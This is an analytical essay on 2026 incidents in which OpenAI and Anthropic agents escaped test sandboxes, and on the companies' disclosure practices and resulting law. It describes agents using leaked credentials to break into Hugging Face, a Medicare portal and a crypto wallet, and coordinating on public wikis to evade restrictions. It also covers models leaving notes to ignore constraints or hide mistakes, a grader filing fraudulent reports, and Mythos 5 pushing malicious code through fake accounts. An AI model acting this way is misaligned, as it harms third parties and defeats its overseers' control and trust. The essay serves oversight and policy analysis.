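OpenAI's models had been misbehaving for two months before the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. It also saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Investigating staff traced the activity to a hacking test and identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July.

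OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may be true, but staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI accepts that it handled early warnings badly, but it worded this differently in two documents published on the same day. The blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have". Lawyers in a later case may notice the difference, because "should" admits a failure rather than just a missed opportunity.

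An independent researcher also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face before July. OpenAI replied that its report had covered the event. The technical report does describe such activity. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used somebody else's leaked Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. On 26 May, agents used six more leaked credentials to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI wrote that it had "no evidence" connecting this activity to the July breach and that it happened in unrelated work.

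OpenAI's reply is fair about the technical report, but the timeline in its blog post, which many more people will have read, includes nothing about Hugging Face before 10 July. Leaving out an unconnected event is defensible in an account of one breach. But Hugging Face and the people whose credentials the agents used would want to know that this had happened before, and having "no evidence" of a connection does not prove there was none.

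### What the outside investigators could establish

METR and Redwood could not settle any of this. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded what staff saw in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two groups also agreed not to examine how OpenAI investigated the breach or planned to prevent another. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report was good but barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

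Even within the agreed dates, METR received only one transcript from before 7 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, though the initial plan was for two. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general terms of the arrangement. To protect itself, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. This is useful because readers can at least tell whether the investigators thought a cut mattered.

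The evidence on the agents is much stronger. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It believes these captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also described agents that recognised they were exceeding their task and went ahead anyway. OpenAI could have published the same findings, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe them.

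Three people could not read all the material, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's work and thought it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR also could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers. The totals are easier to trust than the anecdotes because METR could check its counts against a sample of messages.

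METR was unusually frank about its relationship with OpenAI. It wrote that it had considered that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions but not its substantive conclusions. In October, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for investigators to have wider access, including the ability to search training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour.

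### More disclosures and a lawsuit

KQED warned in July that other developers, including Meta, might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked about any earlier break-ins by its agents.

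Attorney General Bonta obtained information that OpenAI had not disclosed under any reporting rule. According to his November complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told his investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI had no general duty to publish the rest. To show that OpenAI misled people, Bonta would need to identify a company statement implying that the public list was complete or that its testing was safer than it knew it to be.

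Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are OpenAI's own reports of losing control during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have affected nobody outside the company. Bonta should also be careful with the number, because many readers would take it to mean 80 attacks. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta says OpenAI failed to give detailed information on dozens of the incidents. That is a good reason to demand the details, but it doesn't justify counting every case alongside the worst.

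### California's proposals

OpenAI had opposed stricter legislation in California in 2024. On 22 August it asked legislators to strengthen SB 53. According to Goryachev's summary, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. These changes address weaknesses that the breach exposed, but they would not by themselves change which incidents a developer must report.

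Governor Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen the duty to report, cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

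LawAI has proposed more specific wording, which would require developers to report certain events whether or not any harm followed. These events include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and theft of unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into them. The state could compel records and testimony, and warn other developers exposed to the same weakness.

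### How much should developers have to report?

Arnold and Llerena make a persuasive case for a lower threshold. If developers report only mass deaths or billion-dollar losses, the government will learn little that isn't already in the news. The most capable models are often still in internal use before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, where outsiders cannot observe them. Relying on voluntary disclosure also penalises openness, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had already suggested. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published findings about agents that disabled its monitoring.

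Opponents of SB 53 argued in 2025 that it already required too much of developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the law made them spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). That argument is weaker now that a model has broken into another company. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) warns that self-serving hype about the breach could push regulators towards the wrong fixes.

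The best argument for a narrow rule is that if companies had to report every circumvention of a control, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. LawAI's wording would also need a rule for counting incidents, since an attack by 700 agents might be one incident or 700. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make.

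The volume of incidents is a reason to sort them by type, but a threshold of death or injury is a poor way to do it. California could require a short, confidential notice within 48 hours whenever a model enters another party's system without permission, and a fuller report once the developer has investigated. Failed escapes and cheating that stayed inside the company could go into a quarterly summary. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to file a notice about the Hugging Face breach by 22 July, a day after it told the public. The agents' use of leaked Hugging Face credentials in May would also have required a notice, while a failed attempt to reach the internet earlier that month would have gone into the summary.

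A wider reporting duty could tempt developers to look less hard for incidents, because the deadline starts only when they discover one. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Protecting companies that report would also help. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests going further by shielding companies from sanctions for what they report, as aviation regulators do. That shield would be too generous if it covered the conduct itself, since a developer could then escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. A prompt and complete report could reasonably be grounds for a lower penalty.

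Most of these proposals concern what developers tell the government. LawAI proposes that the state publish anonymised findings, but someone whose website an AI agent had broken into might still not learn who was responsible unless the developer chose to say so.

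## The wiki incident: what OpenAI knew and did not publish

In June 2026, thousands of posts appeared under unfamiliar names on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. A moderator began deleting the posts. The posts stopped on 22 June. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge that its agents had written them until 5 September, the day after a group of outside researchers published the evidence.

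### Names, addresses and a visit from San Francisco

TechSpot reported that the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, found the posts in late August. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and counted roughly 18,000 posts by AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About 17,000 were on DSEwiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The agents had been taking timed tests and used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. They first posted on DSEwiki on 24 May. The programmer Simon Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline lists test edits on a different wiki from 11 May, which probably explains why some news reports give six weeks rather than four.

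*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names and that about half of the accounts referred to OpenAI, including one called "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone prove little, because anyone can use any name on an open wiki, and a prankster who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have chosen names like these. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. This is consistent with a large automated operation, but many companies rent computers from Azure.

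The timing is much better evidence. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing DSEwiki, moving around the site as a person would. The editing, which the moderator's deletions had failed to stop, ended the next day. A prankster could have faked the names and rented the same cloud servers, but could not easily have browsed from inside OpenAI. It is far more likely that staff found the posts and shut the agents down than that a curious employee happened to find the site just before an unrelated test ended. The addresses do not show who was reading, how much they understood or whether they told their managers.

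In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI identified whose agents had used DSEwiki but did not say when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. As Nolan reports it, OpenAI denied only that company lawyers had pressured the employees, which does not rule out pressure from executives who are not lawyers.

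The researchers published their data so that others could check and extend their work. Volunteers soon found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the agents on those sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI". The qualifier is sensible, because OpenAI's admission about one wiki does not establish who posted on the others. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, three years too early.

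### Research finding or security incident

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to write up in system cards and other research publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, but had seen the wiki posts as more of the behaviour it had already described in research on its coding agents. OpenAI accepted that this approach had become harder to defend because misalignment had begun to have "new types of real-world impact" in 2026. It also said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

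OpenAI's best defence is that the agents did not need to break into DSEwiki, which lets anyone edit. There is also no sign that they took private data from it. But OpenAI had meant its test environment to stop the agents from posting anything on the internet, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), and some posts discussed how to attack the wiki itself. OpenAI's own containment had therefore failed, which is a security matter even if no one else's security failed. Calling something research also does not settle who should be told about it. For example, a hospital that studies an outbreak of infection for a journal article still has to tell the patients.

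An email from OpenAI on 21 June would have told the moderator who was responsible and whether the posts were likely to return. This would have helped only a little, because the agents were gone a day later. Operators of the other sites would have gained more from being told, because they did not know there were posts to look for.

Less than three weeks after the editing stopped, other OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board again and attacked Hugging Face. Public disclosure in June might not have prevented the attack, since only OpenAI could repair its test environment. But preparing a public account would have required senior people to find out what had happened, and in July the leaders handling an outage did not understand what the agents were doing. Disclosure might also have helped Hugging Face guess sooner who had attacked it.

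OpenAI's silence mattered most to people trying to judge the company afterwards. The period that OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate began on 26 June, four days after the last edits to the wiki. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. Refusing to answer people who have good reason to ask goes beyond failing to volunteer information, though it is not lying.

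OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, although the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have filed it only as a precaution, but the filing still fits poorly with the claim that the episode was a research matter.

The one good reason for some delay was that publishing the posts in June would have shown other people the agents' advice on evading restrictions. That does not explain eleven weeks of silence, because OpenAI could have left out the details and written privately to the site's operators.

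### How the disclosure framework works

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, together with its first six reports. Any employee can flag a case and ask for public disclosure, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company's safety and alignment teams investigate, and their senior staff decide whether to publish. They consider what happened, what remains unknown and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company.

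Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12;
- complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody else, which have no fixed timetable.

This gives priority to cases that are easy to explain. OpenAI could publish a case of a model inventing a citation on its website within six working days, but it promises no date to a company whose server an agent has entered. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). It told Hugging Face quickly in July, which the slow track allows but does not require. The fault is treating notification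 and publication as one process. A full public account may take months, but a private warning needs only enough evidence to show that somebody may be at risk.

Each report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI may publish before it has solved the problem, which should shorten delays. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to publish several cases together.

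OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs. The warning is fair, but that frequency is what many readers most want to know. In one of the first cases, a version of OpenAI's Astra model in training left itself notes with instructions to disregard its normal constraints. This happened 27 times, which OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams called relatively infrequent. Without the total number of notes, nobody outside the company can tell whether he is right.

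### The first six reports

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the other five reports, which range from small deceptions to unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol, also in training, left itself instructions to hide mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked". Another model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county, failed to find the figures, and made them up. One model solved a question itself, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. In another case, agents used an internal software store as a message board. In the last, agents put files on public websites although their instructions allowed only local files.

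None of these cases was as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and headlines about agents "going rogue" describe some of them poorly. An invented citation is a familiar failure, but using someone else's credentials is worse because it involves a third party who may want to know. A list that mixes the two is useful to researchers but could mislead other readers about how dangerous each case was.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that in the last six months the company had "observed" the behaviour in these reports. Yet the earliest example of the invented citation dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both statements could be true if staff didn't find that example until later, but readers need both dates to see that.

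### Late discovery and late disclosure

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four it added that week all dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

A company may disclose an incident late because it discovered the incident late or because it knew and chose to wait. Late discovery means its monitoring was too weak or too infrequent, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery will not help. Such a deadline can shorten the delay when the company already knows. In some cases, the published dates make it possible to separate the two causes, at least roughly.

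| Case | Event | OpenAI knew | Public account | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DSEwiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | 5 September | About 4 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 24 September | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | By 16 October | About 10 to 14 weeks | About 2 to 6 weeks |
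| False reports by an automated grader | 6 October | Not stated | By 16 October | Unknown | 10 days at most |

In the wallet case, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a test. Most of the delay in publishing that case came before OpenAI knew about it. In the wiki case, most of the delay came after OpenAI knew, if the visitors of 21 June were staff who understood what they saw. In the grader case, a model that OpenAI uses to mark other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports. OpenAI published that case within ten days, so it can publish quickly when a case is recent and internal.

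Late discovery excuses OpenAI only in part, because it had chosen to run agents with live internet access before it was monitoring all their activity. It has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. It could have done at least some of this before the summer.

OpenAI labeled two of the four cases published that week "critical." In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website. Withholding the name may protect a site that has not yet fixed its weakness, provided that OpenAI has told the site's operators. If OpenAI has not told them, a public report that omits the name does not warn them.

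### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

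The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

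The size of the review can reasonably explain the weeks before 12 August, but not the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. During those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a public-facing government server that the agency was unaware of, and another intruder could have found it.

The email's content was better than its delivery. OpenAI described the weakness, said that its model had read internal files and created a test file, and offered a technical briefing. It reported finding no evidence that the model had reached patient records. But it called the subject a "security vulnerability", a term commonly used in tips from strangers, and sent the message to a mailbox that staff appear to have checked once a day. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety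 standards and criminal penalties*. Whether Altman knew of the breach by then is not public, but someone at OpenAI could still have telephoned the agency.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its way of giving notice was unacceptable. It dates the breach to 18 July, a month after it happened, which makes OpenAI look quicker than it was. Albanese was right about the delay, but the government was slow too. An attacker copying patient records could have done real damage in the five days that Services Australia took to confirm the weakness.

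The harm in this case was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Ministers did well to say so while still criticising OpenAI. Marles was less reliable when he said that the agents' activity on three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the documents published in November, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three bodies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Marles should correct the remark, because a failed attempt to get restricted data is not normal use, even though the agents may well have obtained only public information from those sites.

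### Australia's response

Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026), but the rule did not oblige OpenAI to report what its agent had done to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify their agents' victims, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks.

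On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", and that it will consider a new offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. The laws are due in 2027. HeadTopics reports that companies that give timely notice can expect some protection from penalties, but that it is unclear how soon they must report.

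OpenAI is unlikely to face charges over the Medicare breach. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told TimesLIVE that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But human hackers usually intend to break in, and OpenAI says it had no such intent. The proposed offence would avoid that difficulty because it would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

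The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. That may justify withholding technical details, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the whole account of how officials handled the notice, much of which the government later released in the emails.

### RubyGems and other affected parties

OpenAI acknowledged the May intrusion into RubyGems, the software library, only after others had reported it. Anyone who had installed one of the packages that tried to steal credentials would have needed to change their passwords immediately. A late notice could have harmed them more than it harmed Australia, where the exposed data was not sensitive. Without knowing who had sent the packages, the people running the library could remove them but would have had trouble judging whether the attack was over.

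On 5 September OpenAI said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in "less significant ways". Starting with the worst cases makes sense, but OpenAI can see only its own side of each event. A visit that looks trivial in its logs may have reached something the site's owner considers private, and a short notice lets the owner decide how serious it was.

### What employees can do

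The employees who spoke to Reuters took a considerable risk by disclosing what OpenAI had not published. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets staff internally report breaches of its AI safety policies, as well as unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, "including media leaks". An employee who thinks the public has received a false account can therefore complain through the same channel that a colleague can use to report them for telling a journalist.

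The framework of 16 September improves on this by letting any employee propose a public report. But the company's safety and alignment leaders still decide whether to publish it, so the framework helps most when they have not noticed a problem. It helps an employee much less if they believe that those leaders, or the executives above them, want to keep the problem quiet.

AIWI, which advises people inside AI companies, warns that reporting internally can also be dangerous. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that reporting externally is safer, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters will make up most of the retaliation cases whichever route is riskier.

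SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

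An employee who knew about the wiki would have struggled to meet these conditions. The posts endangered nobody's life, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far did not cover such events. The employee might have argued that OpenAI was breaching SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. Even then, the statute protects reports to officials and colleagues, not to journalists or the moderator of a wiki.

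People who had left OpenAI once had even less freedom. In 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Windows Central recounts that even admitting the agreement existed breached it. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harsher terms, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer suggested that such agreements might explain why a group of current and former staff who went public in 2024 gave so few details.

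A confidentiality agreement can protect legitimate secrets, such as an unfixed weakness. But under a promise not to criticise, a former employee could not safely say that OpenAI's explanation of the wiki was weak, even using only public facts. Companies have no good safety reason to restrict such criticism, and doing so keeps the people best able to spot a misleading statement from helping others recognise it.

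### Should companies write their own disclosure rules?

OpenAI published 19 cases in a month under its framework, and no American law would have required it to publish most of them. Australia's legislation will not arrive until 2027. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported misalignment months after the event, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so a common standard could improve reporting beyond OpenAI. Company rules can also cover events that researchers can learn from but that a statute should probably leave alone, such as an invented citation.

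OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. They could learn from its early experience which details a company can establish within a week and which take longer.

However, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, judges how serious they are and can change the rules. By Bonta's count, it had disclosed only about a third of its known losses of control by November. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest were trivial, because the framework does not require OpenAI to publish a case or explain why it withheld one. OpenAI also faces no penalty for missing a deadline that it only "aims" to meet. Johnston said that "voluntary disclosure has its limits", and the wiki incident supports his point, since OpenAI promised the framework only after researchers had exposed the posts.

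Company rules are adequate for sharing research on how models misbehave, provided that nobody mistakes the published cases for a full list. They are a poor way to decide how soon a developer tells a website's owner that an AI agent has broken into the site. The owner did not agree to the test and has no influence over the company's priorities, so the law should set the deadline, counted from when the developer has good reason to think its agent was responsible.

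OpenAI could make its reports more informative without waiting for legislation. It could publish a monthly count of the cases its staff had flagged, along with how many were still on the slow track and how long each had been there. This would show whether the difficult cases are ever published, without teaching anyone how to attack a system.

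## Anthropic, 2026: outside bodies examine and dispute its safety claims

OpenAI largely decided which of its agents' failures to make public. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had less control over what the public heard about its record in the autumn of 2026. On 20 October METR disputed the evidence behind Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Three days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained how Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's software project during an AISI test. On 18 November a group of critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

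AISI mostly described what a model had done, METR judged an estimate, and the critics judged Anthropic as a whole. The day after the critics' statement, Anthropic listed its shares, which gave investors new grounds to sue over what the company says about safety.

### The attack on a real project

In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

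AISI says nobody was harmed in the real world. The event was still both an incident and a near miss. Anthropic's statement that the model "impacted" real people is compatible with AISI's account, since a maintainer dealing with invented colleagues loses time even if the malicious code gets no further.

AISI's reference number for the incident suggests a date of 28 July, and AISI published a first report on 4 August. Anthropic commented that day, so it knew of the incident by then. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as not yet sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action". AISI did well to publish within about a week and to say what it did not know.

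It is less clear when the maintainer found out. The incident summary in AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), does not include that date. The date matters more than the others because the maintainer was the one deciding whether to accept the code.

AISI had the main responsibility for telling both the maintainer and Anthropic because it ran the test, chose to connect it to the internet and held the logs. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the attack to California, since nobody was hurt and the model had deceived a stranger, not its developer. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Those agreements would be a good place to settle who warns an outsider and how fast.

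### Two explanations

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings, then published separate analyses on 23 October. They agree on what happened and that it was grave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls it "a serious incident", and Anthropic calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

To find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, AISI replayed the worst run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of its progress. AISI added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run AISI observed. But when AISI asked it about the attack separately, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four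 pieces had been added. Even after AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason that AISI identified supported continuing the attack. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but say their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

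AISI and Anthropic disagree most about what has happened since. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic's models. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer, but they were much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. AISI is right, given these results, and Anthropic should mention the doubt whenever it cites the lower figures.

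Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic analysis of a similar incident in the company's own tests. According to that analysis, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Both statements could be true, since they concern different events and perhaps different monitors. Anthropic could settle the matter by running its monitors on AISI's transcripts and publishing the results.

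AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own model, so each had a reason to emphasize the other's part. AISI's October report is almost entirely about the model, and Anthropic notes in its opening paragraph that AISI had enabled internet access. Both also acknowledged their own part. AISI wrote that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, and Anthropic accepted that the failures were not necessarily confined to hacking tests. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for a third opinion.

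### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic had been less careful when it first explained similar incidents in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some that turned out to have internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious, and said it had notified everyone affected. Anthropic corrected the count well, because it explained why the first figure was too low.

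According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote in a letter to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this claim.

The sentence had some basis. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. That error explains how Claude could reach other people's systems, but not why it kept going when there were signs that they were real. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in October that the letter could have been handled better. Members of Congress needed the correction more than blog readers did, because they might have been writing laws based on the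 original.

### How METR could agree and still object

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also retroactively worsened a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters. The second change was a correction in the strict sense, because the gap must already have existed when Anthropic published its first report in February.

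In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These positions are consistent because a developer can argue for low risk in several ways. It can say that its models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that its monitoring would catch an attempt, or that training has made the models unwilling to try. METR relied mainly on the first argument and gave much less weight to the other two. Similarly, a surveyor might agree that a bridge is safe this week because only bicycles use it, but reject the engineer's calculations for lorries.

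The difference is important because models become more capable every few months. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the next model needs a new argument. An honest summary by either side has to include both METR's agreement with Anthropic and its criticism. Leaving out the criticism would hide the need for a new argument, and reporting only the criticism might lead readers to think METR had found the models dangerous.

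METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who started with even odds and then saw a "low" rating should be only about 54% confident that the risk is low (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54), so the rating would be weak evidence even if it were correct.

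METR (2026) had already raised a similar objection in May, when it concluded after a review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

### What withheld evidence does to a correction

Anthropic showed METR examples that it had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for the omissions, they made Anthropic look better.

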